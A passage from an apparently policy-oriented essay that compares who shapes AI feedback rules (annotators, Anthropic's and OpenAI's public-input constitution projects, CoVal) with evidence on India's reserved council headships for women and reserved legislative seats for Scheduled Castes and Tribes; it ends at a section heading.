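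Developers have good reasons to limit annotators' discretion. If each annotator applies a personal standard and annotators flag more answers this month than last, the developer can't easily tell whether the model got worse or the staff changed. Written rules also let outsiders see and criticise what the developer is trying to do, which they can't do when the standard is the unrecorded preferences of several hundred contractors. OpenAI describes its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, as a shared framework for training and evaluation and a reference point that people can criticise.

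Safety is another reason developers don't leave every decision to annotators. An annotator comparing two answers to one person may reasonably see nothing wrong with a message that persuades that person to vote, but the developer has to consider what happens when a campaign sends millions of these messages, each adapted to its reader. The law also limits what a developer can leave to annotators. If annotators preferred an answer that taught a manager how to avoid hiring women without being sued, the developer would still have to reject it.

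Critics reply that guidelines contain values too. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of the crowd worker", in which either the annotators or whoever writes their guidelines decides for everyone else. Their example is the statement "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems", which some people would call hate speech and others a political opinion. A precise rule would make annotators label it consistently, but only by adopting one of the two views.

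*Label from Somewhere* (2026), by Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, adds that demographic records are too crude to fix this, because different parts of a person's background matter for different questions. A deaf Muslim woman may judge one answer as a deaf person and another as a Muslim. The researchers asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of short texts and to say which parts of their identity had influenced their ratings. The workers became more aware of the limits of their view, and some changed their minds, although describing painful experiences could be upsetting.

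Such explanations would let a developer distinguish a deaf annotator's objection to an insult from her dislike of a long answer, but they are slow to collect. Participants took 32 minutes on average, including an introduction, to complete two rounds, and earned £9 an hour. Each judgement therefore costs about £2.40 in wages, and 100,000 would cost £240,000. A developer could more easily afford explanations for a few hundred disputed items than for a whole training set.

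The developers' arguments are strongest where an answer could break the law or do harm on a large scale. They are weaker on the implant question, where a company doesn't obviously know better than deaf people. If guidelines determine the answers to such questions, having deaf people help write the guidelines is more useful than adding them to the annotator pool.

### When an AI model applies the rules

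The shift to AI feedback strengthens that point. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, the company writes a constitution for its chatbot. For each prompt, a grader model picks which of two answers better fits one of the constitution's principles. The company then trains the chatbot on these choices, much as it would on an annotator's.

An annotator quota doesn't cover the grader's choices, but human annotators may still influence them indirectly, because developers usually train the grader on human preferences at some stage. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that earlier training on data related to human preferences probably affected how the company's model for ranking answers by the Model Spec interpreted the rules. So the choice of annotators for one model could affect a later one, though the effect would be very hard to trace.

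The public can influence such a system most directly through its rules, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this with about a thousand people.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe a sample of 1,002 adults chosen to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match it on race because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. Participants in a trial run had been confused, so the researchers accepted only people who had read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. This limited the sample to Americans who already took some interest in AI.

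Participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own. This gave them more freedom than annotators have, since someone who disliked all the options could write another. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. But moderators then removed about three-quarters of the statements, leaving 275. Many of those removed were duplicates, nonsense or abuse. Others asked for things a constitution couldn't deliver, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

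To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, they estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree, and multiplied the two probabilities. A statement needed a result of about 0.72, which takes roughly 85 per cent agreement in both groups. A statement with 90 per cent agreement in one group and 60 per cent in the other would get 0.54 and fail, even if the first group was much larger.

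This protects a minority from being outvoted, but only if its members vote alike on enough issues for the software to treat them as a group. Suppose deaf people made up a tenth of each of the two groups, and all of them rejected a statement that every hearing participant supported. The statement would score 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and would go into the constitution.

The researchers set the threshold so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, because they didn't know how training would work with a constitution of a very different length. They also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the grader.

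About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. Anthropic's own account of the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports that the public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on being accessible to people with disabilities. The public constitution left out statements that divided the two groups, including one that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare. The public therefore had the least influence on the questions whose answers depended most on who took part.

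Anthropic trained one small model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public model was less biased in all nine categories of a test for reliance on stereotypes, with some of the largest improvements on disability and physical appearance. Anthropic called the overall difference small. Huang and colleagues report that on contentious subjects, the public model tended to reframe the matter positively where one might expect it to refuse.

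Neither model was clearly closer to the public's opinions. Anthropic compared the models' answers to survey questions with those of Americans from different groups. Both models resembled liberals more than conservatives, and the public model generally matched the groups slightly less closely than the company's model did. The training may still have worked, because a chatbot that follows a public demand for impartiality may answer opinion surveys unlike most members of the public. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how faithfully the public model followed the public's rules. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, which it later called a probable mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts.

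The experiment shows that replacing the rules can change a model. It can't show that the representative sample was responsible, because nobody trained a third model on rules from an unrepresentative group, such as a thousand young men. The public model was only an experiment. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

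### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI looked for places where people disagreed with its existing rules. In 2025 it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They varied in age, gender, race and education, but all had to read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each, and explained their ranking. The researchers had generated three of the four answers to reflect different views of how a model should respond, which avoids some of the similarity between answers that limits ordinary comparisons.

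OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which participants didn't read, and compared its rankings with theirs. They agreed about 80 per cent of the time. It is hard to tell how much this agreement reflects support for the rules, since the ranking model had probably already absorbed some human preferences. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

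Researchers and AI models then drafted changes to bring the rules closer to the participants' views, and OpenAI's staff decided which to adopt. The staff were less likely to accept changes to the rules that rank highest in the Model Spec. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the drafts reflected what they meant.

OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's account of the project, reproduces one change, which was mostly a clarification. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't manipulate people by exploiting their individual or demographic characteristics. The new rule allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and specifies that this applies to any politician, party or campaign.

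OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that had considerable public support. Many participants wanted the model to write political messages tailored to particular readers. OpenAI refused because of the danger of targeting individuals at scale, and its rules for political campaigns prohibit such messages even if a person reviews each one. A large share of participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it already intended to allow this but needed to develop safeguards first. In October 2025, its chief executive announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). The announcement matched what participants wanted, but it isn't evidence that they caused the change, because OpenAI had said it already intended to make it.

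OpenAI's reasons for caution are sensible. Participants judged each answer separately, without having to weigh erotica against children's safety or persuasion against mass manipulation. They might have decided differently after hearing those arguments. But the company weighed these concerns itself. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion and had no authority over the rules.

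The project also focused on preferences the participants shared. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) returns to their disagreements. During the original study, participants scored possible criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could write their own. *CoVal* collects about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts. For example, a deaf participant who disliked every answer about implants could have written that a good answer should not describe deafness as a problem to fix.

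The full version of the dataset gives such a person considerable weight. A criterion's weight is proportional to its average score times the fourth root of the number of people who scored it. If she gave her own criterion 10 and nobody else saw it, it would count as much as one that 16 people gave an average of 5. This preserves some information about how much people care, which ordinary comparisons lose, but it also rewards exaggeration.

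A shorter version keeps at most four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the Islamic context and others wanted no religious commentary, and the shorter version includes neither preference. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in the pool.

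They tested both versions on new answers with 982 people, including 297 who hadn't taken part before. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, and both versions matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of the pairs. The short version did as well as the full one, but this is poor evidence that it loses little of importance, because a small group's objections would hardly affect the crowd's ranking. OpenAI published the criteria as a tool for studying disagreement and said that they represent the participants' views, not its own.

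## What happened when village council headships were reserved for women

The head of an Indian village council has a budget for wells and roads and, at least formally, more discretion than most annotators. Reserving that job for women is therefore more likely to change the results than reserving annotation jobs for them.

The reservations come from the 73rd Amendment to India's constitution, which parliament passed in 1992. According to *Two Hundred and Fifty-Thousand Democracies* (George, Rao and Sharan, 2024), a review of research on village government, the amendment created about 250,000 village councils covering 800 million people. States had to hold regular council elections and reserve at least a third of the seats and a third of the headships for women. More than 1.4 million women now hold local office. But Kumar and Bakshi (2026) interviewed some of them for *From margins to leadership*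 and concluded that this hasn't given women real power over decisions.

A typical council covers around 10,000 people in several villages. It builds and repairs local infrastructure and decides who qualifies for welfare schemes. Decisions are made by majority vote, and the head has no veto but is the only full-time member. At first, West Bengal reserved ordinary seats but not headships. Women won 36 per cent of the seats in 1993 but became head in only 196 of 3,324 councils, so in 1998 the state began reserving headships too.

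### How officials choose the councils

Voters who elect a woman may also want different things from their council, so comparing places that elect women with places that elect men would be misleading. Reserving headships for women at random avoids this problem. In West Bengal, officials listed the councils in each district by serial numbers that predated the reform and reserved every third headship, starting with the first. At the next election they started with the second. This is a fixed rule rather than a true lottery, but a council's serial number is unrelated to its villages' need for wells. Rajasthan's official policy is to draw lots.

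In the West Bengal district that researchers have studied most, reserved and unreserved villages had similar literacy, irrigation and water supply before the reform. After it, women headed all the reserved councils and only 6.5 per cent of the others.

However, comparing reserved and unreserved councils can't measure everything the reform did. Any council may be reserved next time, and men who head unreserved councils may behave differently because they know this. If every council in India built more wells for that reason, the comparison would show no effect.

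### More wells, and better or worse roads

For *Women as Policy Makers*, Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) collected data on 265 councils. Their main comparisons cover 161 in Birbhum, a district of West Bengal, and 100 in Udaipur, a poorer and much drier district of Rajasthan. In Birbhum, groups of villagers drew a map of the local wells, roads and other facilities and said which ones the council had built or repaired since the last election. The researchers collected the same information in Udaipur for the previous two years.

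The researchers also needed to know what women and men wanted. People may give a survey the answer that sounds best, so the researchers counted the formal requests and complaints that each sex had brought to the council in the previous six months. Bringing one takes a trip to the council office, which suggests the person cares about the matter. The table shows what share of the requests about public works concerned water, roads and irrigation, and what the councils did.

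| | Women's requests | Men's requests | Reserved councils | Unreserved councils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water, West Bengal | 31% | 17% | 23.8 facilities built or repaired per village | 14.7 |
| Roads, West Bengal | 31% | 25% | 41% of villages had good roads | 23% |
| Irrigation, West Bengal | 4% | 20% | 3.0 facilities built or repaired per village | 3.4 |
| Drinking water, Rajasthan | 54% | 43% | 7.3 facilities built or repaired per hamlet | 4.7 |
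| Roads, Rajasthan | 13% | 23% | 90% of hamlets had good roads | 98% |

Women asked for water more often than men did in both states, and councils with reserved headships provided about 60 per cent more of it than unreserved councils. Women carry most of the water, so a nearby well saves them a lot of work.

Reserved councils had better roads in West Bengal but worse ones in Rajasthan. In West Bengal, women supply most of the labour for roadworks and asked for roads more often than men did. In Rajasthan, both sexes work on the roads, but men have more use for roads because they travel long distances to find jobs. If women heads were simply more honest or more energetic than men, we would expect better roads in both states.

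These estimates are imprecise. The true gain in West Bengal could be anywhere from about one to seventeen drinking-water facilities per village, and the road result in Rajasthan is only just statistically significant. Irrigation doesn't fit the pattern. Men in West Bengal asked for it far more often than women did, yet reserved councils built almost as much of it as unreserved ones. The figures for men's requests in West Bengal come from only 48 villages. The hamlets studied in Udaipur were in villages where a local charity worked, and they may not be typical of Rajasthan.

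### Shared priorities, not closer attention

A woman who heads a council might build more wells because she listens to the women who ask for them, or because she wants wells herself. Chattopadhyay and Duflo could test the first explanation because women had asked for water in some villages of a district and not in others. If women heads listened to women more closely than men do, reserved councils should have favoured the villages where women had asked, but the estimated effect was close to zero in West Bengal and negative in Rajasthan.

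Chattopadhyay and Duflo conclude that women heads served other women better because they wanted the same things. This matches the citizen-candidate model, in which the winner does what she already wanted to do. An annotator quota depends on the same mechanism.

The researchers inferred this mechanism by ruling out others, since they didn't ask the heads what they wanted to build. Village women may also have had more influence under reserved councils. In West Bengal, women had brought a request or complaint in 20 per cent of villages with reserved councils, compared with 11 per cent elsewhere, and made up 9.8 per cent of people at village meetings, compared with 6.9 per cent. This could have put pressure on the council even if no single request decided where a well went. But in Rajasthan, reservation had no such effect on women's participation, and reserved councils still provided more water.

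Women heads also differed from men in ways that had nothing to do with their priorities. Those in reserved councils in Birbhum had almost three years less schooling than the heads of unreserved councils and were more often officially poor, and 89 per cent had never sat on a council before. Chattopadhyay and Duflo therefore compared them with three other sets of heads:

- heads of councils where the previous head couldn't stand again, so that everyone was new to the job
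- heads whose own position would be reserved for a woman at the next election, so that most of them couldn't keep it
- men in headships reserved for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, whose wealth was similar to that of the women in such posts

In all three comparisons, women heads provided 8 to 11 more drinking-water facilities per village. With fewer councils, none of the three estimates is statistically significant by itself, but a combined measure of how well investment matched women's requests hardly changed.

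### What later studies found

Researchers who looked for the same effects elsewhere found mixed results. Ban and Rao (2008), in *Tokenism or Agency?*, studied 106 councils in four southern states. Women there also cared more than men about drinking water and sanitation, but reserved councils provided no more of either than unreserved ones. Green, Singh and Sood, in *New Evidence on the Effects of Randomly Assigned Reservations for Women Leaders*, describe this study and many others, a good number of them unpublished.

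In Karnataka, Nilekani (2010) made 286 comparisons between reserved and unreserved councils, and only six were statistically significant, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. Priebe (2017) found that women in 32 councils in Maharashtra became more active in village politics under a woman head, but bus stops were the only service he examined that improved. Rajaraman and Gupta (2008) found that reservation had no effect on water spending across 780 councils in four states.

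Gajwani and Zhang's study of 144 councils in Tamil Nadu partly supports Chattopadhyay and Duflo's findings, although it is usually counted among the failures to find an effect. Men there cared more about schools than women did, and councils headed by men did more for schools. In West Bengal, too, men had asked for education more often than women, and unreserved councils were more likely to have set up informal schools.

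Other studies are clearly favourable. Cassan and Vandewalle (2021) found in a 2005 national survey that women heads were much more likely than men to act on women's priorities. Deininger, Jin and colleagues studied public works and women's employment, and Green and colleagues report that more people held cards entitling them to public employment after a reservation. Green and colleagues also credit Deininger's team with a survey of 242 villages in 16 states, in which women spent less time fetching water as years under reservation increased. Paul, Nagarajan and Deininger (2012), in *Can Political Reservations Empower Women and Affect Economic Outcomes?*, found lasting effects across India on women's readiness to raise problems with the authorities and their bargaining power at home.

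A study of a hundred councils can easily miss a modest effect and can also find a large one by chance. Green and colleagues therefore used official records for 4,351 councils in Rajasthan, more than forty times as many as Chattopadhyay and Duflo had there. Their paper is a preliminary draft, so the figures may change.

They looked mainly at India's rural employment guarantee, which promises each household that wants it up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Village councils propose the projects, such as roads, ponds and irrigation channels, and the head plays a large part in running them. Councils whose headships were not reserved for women in 2005 or 2010 completed an average of 51.6 projects between 2011 and 2014. The estimated effect of reservation on this number was −0.03 for 2005 and −0.86 for 2010, both well within the range of chance.

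The results were the same for projects of particular interest to women or men. Councils averaged 5.8 water-conservation projects, and reservation in 2010 added 0.05. Allowing for chance, the true increase is unlikely to be more than about 9 per cent, far below the 56 per cent rise in drinking-water facilities that Chattopadhyay and Duflo found in Udaipur. The number of road projects didn't change significantly either. Reservation also had no consistent effect on schools, vaccination or children's nutrition in a village survey several years later.

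A single term may be too short for a newcomer to achieve much, so the researchers also compared councils reserved at four elections in a row with councils reserved at none of them. They again found no significant difference, but they couldn't rule one out, because the two groups included only 143 councils in total. The data are compatible with anything from about 25% fewer projects to about 50% more. The comparison is also less reliable because parts of Rajasthan began rotating reservations after 2010 instead of drawing lots.

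The results from Uttar Pradesh are much firmer. Bose and Das (2018) had found that reservation increased employment and some kinds of water project in nine districts there. Green and colleagues rebuilt the data and found little sign of this in the same districts. Across 21,627 councils in the state, reservation had almost no effect on the number or type of projects. The one clear exception was that councils reserved in 2005 had about 4 per cent fewer employment cards, the opposite of what Deininger's team had reported.

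### When somebody else runs the council

In Chattopadhyay and Duflo's model, a council's decisions are a weighted average of what the head wants and what the local elite, who are mostly men, want. Suppose a woman head would spend 50 per cent of the budget on water, a man 30 per cent and the elite 20 per cent. If the head's wishes count for half, a woman's council will spend 35 per cent and a man's 25 per cent. If they count for a tenth, the figures are 23 and 21 per cent. The model therefore suggests that a reservation can fail either because women and men heads want much the same things or because the head has little influence.

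The most common explanation is that male relatives do the job in place of the elected women. *The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies* (Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood, 2026) reports on calls made in 2024 to council heads in Rajasthan, using the numbers they had given when they stood for election. In reserved councils, someone answered 377 of 500 calls. The elected woman answered 9 per cent of those and a male relative answered 85 per cent, most often her husband. Callers who asked to speak to her were usually refused, and only three were put through. In unreserved councils, the elected head answered 76 per cent of the time.

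Women who had won unreserved headships were almost as hard to reach. Of the 32 whose phones were answered, only five took the call themselves. Male control therefore seems to affect women heads whether or not they owe their position to a quota.

Who answers the phone is an imperfect measure of who runs the council. Fewer rural women than men own a phone (57 per cent compared with 81), and women may be less willing to answer a number they don't recognise. Those differences are too small to explain the whole gap. But a husband who answers his wife's phone doesn't necessarily make the council's decisions. In Birbhum, 43 per cent of women in reserved headships told Chattopadhyay and Duflo that their husbands helped them, yet councils with reserved headships still provided more water.

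Heinze, Brulé and Chauchard found a less extreme problem when they watched heads at work. For *Who Actually Governs?*, they surveyed 320 councils in Maharashtra. They had each council's head, deputy head and civil servant hold a group discussion, and recorded who spoke and who had most influence. They also asked villagers and officials how much the head took part in decisions. On all eight measures, heads of reserved councils had a less central role than other heads, by between 10 and 27 percentage points.

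Chauchard, Brulé and Heinze (2025), in *Inclusive reforms as levers for social exclusion*, extended this work to more than 600 villages and reported who held the influence that women heads lacked. The head was the most influential person in 36 per cent of discussions in unreserved councils but in only 10 per cent in reserved ones. The civil servant's share rose from 40 to 56 per cent, the deputy's from about 14 to 20, and that of the head's spouse from almost nothing to 4. The researchers conclude that most women heads are not stand-ins.

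These figures may understate the husbands' influence, because a husband who settles matters at home doesn't need to dominate the meeting. But they suggest that keeping husbands away would not be enough. Heinze and colleagues saw officials refuse to show women heads the council's budget, government circulars or even the chequebook. The women were also younger, less educated and less well connected than the men, which would have put them at a disadvantage even with fair treatment.

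### Budgets, experience and re-election

Even male heads had less influence in the discussions than the civil servant did. George and colleagues cite some critics of the system who regard village councils as offices that carry out policies made elsewhere. If these critics are right, it hardly matters who the head is.

Chattopadhyay and Duflo write that councils could, in principle, divide their funds as they liked. Green and colleagues argue that councils also had discretion over the employment programme, because those with similar populations and facilities chose very different projects. Those differences show that somebody has a choice, but it could be the civil servant or a powerful family. The programme also limits materials to 40 per cent of a project's cost, since its purpose is to pay wages, so it suits digging ponds better than installing hand pumps. A woman who wanted hand pumps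 might have had to find the money elsewhere.

Inexperience is a weaker explanation for the missing effects. In West Bengal, women heads provided more water than other heads even when all of them were new to the job. Still, experience might help women resist officials and relatives, and few get the chance to gain it. A 2008 government report found that 89 per cent of women representatives didn't stand for election again.

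Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood tested whether a reservation helps women win after it ends, using sixteen years of elections in more than 25,000 councils. In Rajasthan, a reservation at one election changed a woman's chance of winning the next unreserved one by −3 to +1 percentage points. In Uttar Pradesh, it raised the chance by 1 to 4 points, from a base of 15 to 19 per cent. Bhavnani (2009) had found a rise of about 18 points in Mumbai.

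Repeated reservations didn't clearly have a cumulative effect either. In Uttar Pradesh, councils that had been reserved at three elections were about 12 percentage points more likely to elect a woman afterwards, but two reservations had no more effect than the latest one alone. The effect of earlier reservations disappeared when the researchers kept only districts where the assignment looked random, though this left a much smaller sample. They suggest that when villagers deal with a head's husband instead of her, they learn nothing about how well she governs and she gains little experience.

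Villagers' attitudes can still change. In *Powerful Women* (2009), Beaman and colleagues found that after two terms under women heads, villagers were less likely to think women incompetent, although they still disliked having a woman in charge. *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (2012), by mostly the same team, reports that the gap between girls' and boys' ambitions narrowed by 20 to 32 per cent and the gap in their schooling disappeared. A woman head can have this effect on girls even if she delivers no public works, but only if people know that she holds the office.

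Women heads who hope for re-election may have a reason not to follow their own priorities. Green and colleagues point out that men usually cast more than half the votes in village elections, so a woman who wants to win again may promise what men want, as Downs's model of elections would predict. When Rajasthan raised the reserved share of headships from a third to a half, a woman had a better chance of standing in a reserved council again, which gave her more reason to please male voters. Nobody has tested whether this changed how women governed, and there is still little systematic evidence of what women heads want.

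### Whether the effect has faded

The favourable results from West Bengal and Rajasthan date from 2000 to 2002, when reserved headships were new. Green and colleagues, whose data mostly start in 2011, suggest that powerful men may have needed a few elections to learn how to put a wife or mother in office and keep control themselves. The phone survey suggests that such arrangements are now common in Rajasthan, but it can't show an increase because nobody made similar calls in 2000.

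Timing can't fully explain the difference, because Ban and Rao's data also come from 2002. Perhaps the effect depends on the state. One possible reason is that West Bengal's councils had more power than most, since the state had held regular council elections since 1978. But Chattopadhyay and Duflo also found an effect in Rajasthan, which had no regularly elected councils until 1995.

The studies also measured different things. Chattopadhyay and Duflo counted every well and pump that villagers remembered the council building or repairing, whichever budget paid for it. Green and colleagues mostly counted projects in one programme, so they could have missed pumps that a woman head repaired with other money. Villagers' opinion of a woman head may also affect what they remember, and fraud can distort official records. But if reserved councils in Rajasthan had been providing over 50% more water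 for years, one might expect some sign of it in the later village surveys, and Green and colleagues found none.

Reserving headships for women probably changed spending in some places, especially early on, but usually had only a small effect on public works. Green and colleagues' evidence is strong for the employment programme in two northern states, but much weaker for other spending and for states where women heads have more independence. Chattopadhyay and Duflo's evidence that changing who holds office can move decisions towards the priorities of the new office-holder's group is still persuasive, but they studied only two districts, too few to show how often this happens.

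### Rules that kept new heads weak

Chauchard and colleagues argue that the reform produced weak heads because of how politicians designed it. The politicians wanted credit for bringing huge numbers of women into office, but many didn't want to lose control of village politics, so they agreed on a large quota and left out the less visible measures that would have made it effective.

Rotation is the clearest example. In all but one state, a headship reserved at one election normally becomes unreserved at the next, so most women leave after one term, just as they have learned the job. Women's organisations had objected to this in advance and wanted reservations without a time limit. They also wanted some all-women councils, so that a new head wouldn't be alone among experienced men. The government adopted neither proposal. The organisations did win the important argument that women should be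 elected, not appointed by male politicians as an early plan would have allowed.

The amendment also left most details to the states, whose leaders had been more hostile to the quota than the national government. One chief minister threatened to take his state into China if he had to accept the quota. The reform did nothing to prepare civil servants for hundreds of thousands of inexperienced colleagues, and it set no penalty for taking over a head's work. In the Maharashtra survey, 85 per cent of heads thought that someone who did this was unlikely to be punished.

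The researchers base their account of the politicians' motives on interviews, press reports and earlier histories, and accept that they can't prove intent. Parties had found that promising seats to women won votes, which would explain the size of the quota. Neglect could explain the missing safeguards just as well as calculation. No one can observe how the same villages would have fared under a quota without rotation. Rotation also has the advantage of letting far more villages experience having a woman as head.

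Many states have since raised the share of headships reserved for women from a third to a half. This suggests that male politicians either did not see the quota as a threat or had learned that more women in office need not mean less power for men. A developer could likewise double the number of deaf annotators without giving up much control, for example by replacing them all after each project.

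## What reserved seats did for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes

India's constitution has reserved seats for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes in the national parliament and the state assemblies since 1950. As with reserved village headships, voters of every group take part. Women who stand for those headships belong to a group that makes up about half of the electorate, but Scheduled Caste politicians rarely have that advantage. Scheduled Castes are a majority in only 13 of 3,514 state constituencies, according to *From Reservation to Transformation* (Ahmed, 2025). Tribal people live closer together, and they are a majority in about half of the seats reserved for them, according to a draft of *Can Mandated Political Representation Increase Policy Influence for Disadvantaged Minorities?* (Pande, 2002).

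### Elected by other people's votes

Who votes can decide which member of a group wins. Suppose two members of a group compete for a reserved seat. One promises to campaign hard for the group, and gets 90 per cent of its votes and 30 per cent of everyone else's. If the group makes up 20 per cent of voters, she gets 42 per cent of the vote and loses. If it makes up 60 per cent, as it might in a tribal constituency, she gets 66 per cent and wins.

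Before India's independence, B. R. Ambedkar, the leading Dalit politician of the time, wanted reserved seats elected only by Dalits, so that the winners would have to answer to them. Gandhi feared that separate electorates would cut Dalits off from other Hindus. The Poona Pact of 1932 gave Dalits reserved seats but no separate electorate. The political scientist Francesca Jensenius, writing for the policy website Ideas for India, says this design encouraged Scheduled Caste politicians to become "agents of their parties rather than agents of their group".

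The quota puts people in office who would otherwise not be there. In 1967, Scheduled Caste politicians held only four of the 2,723 unreserved seats in state assemblies, and Scheduled Tribe politicians held eight. But the quota doesn't cover the most powerful posts. Ahmed counts 12 Scheduled Caste politicians among 471 chief ministers who led state governments between 1952 and 2023.

### More reserved jobs for castes, more spending for tribes

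A state assembly must reserve seats for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes in proportion to each group's share of the state's population in the last census, so a state with many tribal legislators also has many tribal voters. If that state spends more on tribal welfare, its voters, rather than its legislators, could be the reason.

Pande separated the effect of Scheduled Caste legislators from that of Scheduled Caste voters by using delays in adjusting reserved seats to population. Suppose the 1971 census shows that the Scheduled Castes' share of the population has risen from 14 to 16 per cent in two states. Each state's reserved seats change only at its first election after a national commission has revised them. If one state votes in 1974 and the other in 1977, for three years they have the same share of Scheduled Caste voters but different shares of Scheduled Caste legislators. If their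 policies change differently during those years, the legislators are probably the cause.

The 2003 version of Pande's paper covers 16 large states from 1960 to 1992. The effects differed between the two groups. When the Scheduled Castes' share of seats rose by one percentage point, the share of state government jobs reserved for Scheduled Castes and Tribes rose by about 0.6 points, but spending on Scheduled Caste welfare didn't change. When the Scheduled Tribes' share of seats rose by one point, the share of the budget spent on tribal welfare rose by about 0.8 points, but job quotas didn't change.

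Pande suggests that each group's legislators pursued policies that suited their group. Scheduled Castes were better educated than tribes and lived all over each state, so they had more use for jobs that individuals could apply for. Tribal people lived close together in the countryside, where a housing scheme or student hostel could reach many of them at once. *Politics of Dignity (2026)* gives lower-caste politicians another reason to want government jobs for their group. In data covering five decades, Indian states spent more on redistribution when lower castes were represented among both legislators and officials. This is only a correlation, but legislators may well need sympathetic officials to get anything done.

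The effect on tribal welfare spending is surprisingly large. The average state spent about 3 per cent of its budget on tribal welfare, so in an assembly of 200, two more tribal legislators would have raised that spending by more than a quarter. The estimate is also imprecise. It was 0.97 points in Pande's draft, but the true figure could have been anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.6. The spending data start in 1974 and the government froze the allocation of seats a few years later, so the data include only one or two changes in allocation per state.

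The effect on other programmes is less certain. In the draft, more legislators from either group meant less spending on education and no change in total spending. In the published version, only tribal seats reduced education spending, and they also reduced total spending.

In Pande's theoretical model, a reservation changes policy only if politicians are free to act on their own preferences once elected and the assembly gives each group of legislators influence in proportion to its size. If a simple majority decided everything, the other legislators could block whatever the minority wanted. Averaging annotators' labels similarly gives a minority proportional influence that it can lose under a majority vote. Pande's results suggest that state assemblies work more like an average. Minority legislators can also win by voting together. Between 1967 and 1972, those in the national parliament helped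 to defeat the governing Congress Party on a motion about its failure to implement constitutional safeguards for their groups.

More spending on a group's welfare doesn't guarantee that its members become better off. *The Redistributive Effects of Political Reservation for Minorities* (Chin and Prakash, 2010) applied Pande's method to poverty in the same 16 states and extended the data to 2000. Increasing the share of seats reserved for Scheduled Tribes by one percentage point reduced the poverty rate of the whole population by 1.1 points. Poverty fell more in the countryside (1.2 points) than in towns (0.6), and people far below the poverty line gained as well as those just under it. Seats reserved for Scheduled Castes had no significant effect on poverty.

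The result for tribes is again hard to take at face value. In the early 1980s, poor tribal people made up about 4.6 per cent of India's population. If the estimate were right and nobody else had gained, one extra seat in a hundred would have lifted about a quarter of them out of poverty. Chin and Prakash think that other poor people in towns probably benefited too. The estimate may also be too high, since the data are compatible with a fall in poverty of anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.1 percentage points. For Scheduled Castes, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 1.5 for each extra seat in a hundred, so they don't show that the seats achieved nothing.

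### Why tribes may have gained more than castes

Governments can more easily help people who live close together, because they can build something for a whole village without checking who qualifies. Scheduled Tribes are more geographically concentrated than Scheduled Castes. In 1971, a rural member of a Scheduled Caste had a 19 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person from the same district was also Scheduled Caste. The chance was the same for Scheduled Tribes, although they made up only 8 per cent of the population and Scheduled Castes made up 15 per cent.

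Chin and Prakash therefore tested whether reserved seats reduced rural poverty more in states where the group was more concentrated, and found no sign of this. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because a district contains hundreds of villages and their district-level measure could miss concentration at the village level, where governments build wells and houses. The test also compared tribes in one state with tribes in another, so the difference between tribes and castes could still be due to how concentrated each group is.

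Chin and Prakash found more support for an explanation based on divisions within the Scheduled Castes, which comprise hundreds of castes. Scheduled Caste seats did less to reduce rural poverty in states whose districts had a more diverse mix of castes. In a state with much less caste diversity than average, one more percentage point of Scheduled Caste seats was associated with a fall in rural poverty of about half a point, though this could be due to chance. Members of different castes may compete over the benefits, and the better-off tend to win the reserved seats. A quota for government jobs would mostly help people with enough schooling to apply, which is an example of what Táíwò calls elite capture. However, Chin and Prakash tested several explanations on only 16 states, so one could easily have seemed to fit by chance.

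The evidence on party ties is mixed. The Congress Party campaigned on abolishing poverty in 1971, and tribal voters stayed with it longer than Scheduled Caste voters did. Between 1971 and 1991, its share of the parliamentary seats reserved for tribes fell from 77 to 67 per cent, while its share of those reserved for Scheduled Castes fell from 68 to 41 per cent. If loyalty to Congress explained the gains, reserved seats should have reduced poverty more where Congress won more of them. There was no significant sign of this for tribes. For Scheduled Castes, on one measure, reserved seats did less for the poor where Congress was stronger.

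Another explanation, from Jensenius, is that tribal politicians usually need tribal votes, while Scheduled Caste politicians need votes from outside their group. This fits the theory that outsiders choosing among a group's members will pick the one whose wishes they object to least. None of these studies tests this directly, but researchers could do so by comparing tribal seats where tribal voters are a majority with those where they aren't, since there are many of each.

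### No difference between neighbouring constituencies

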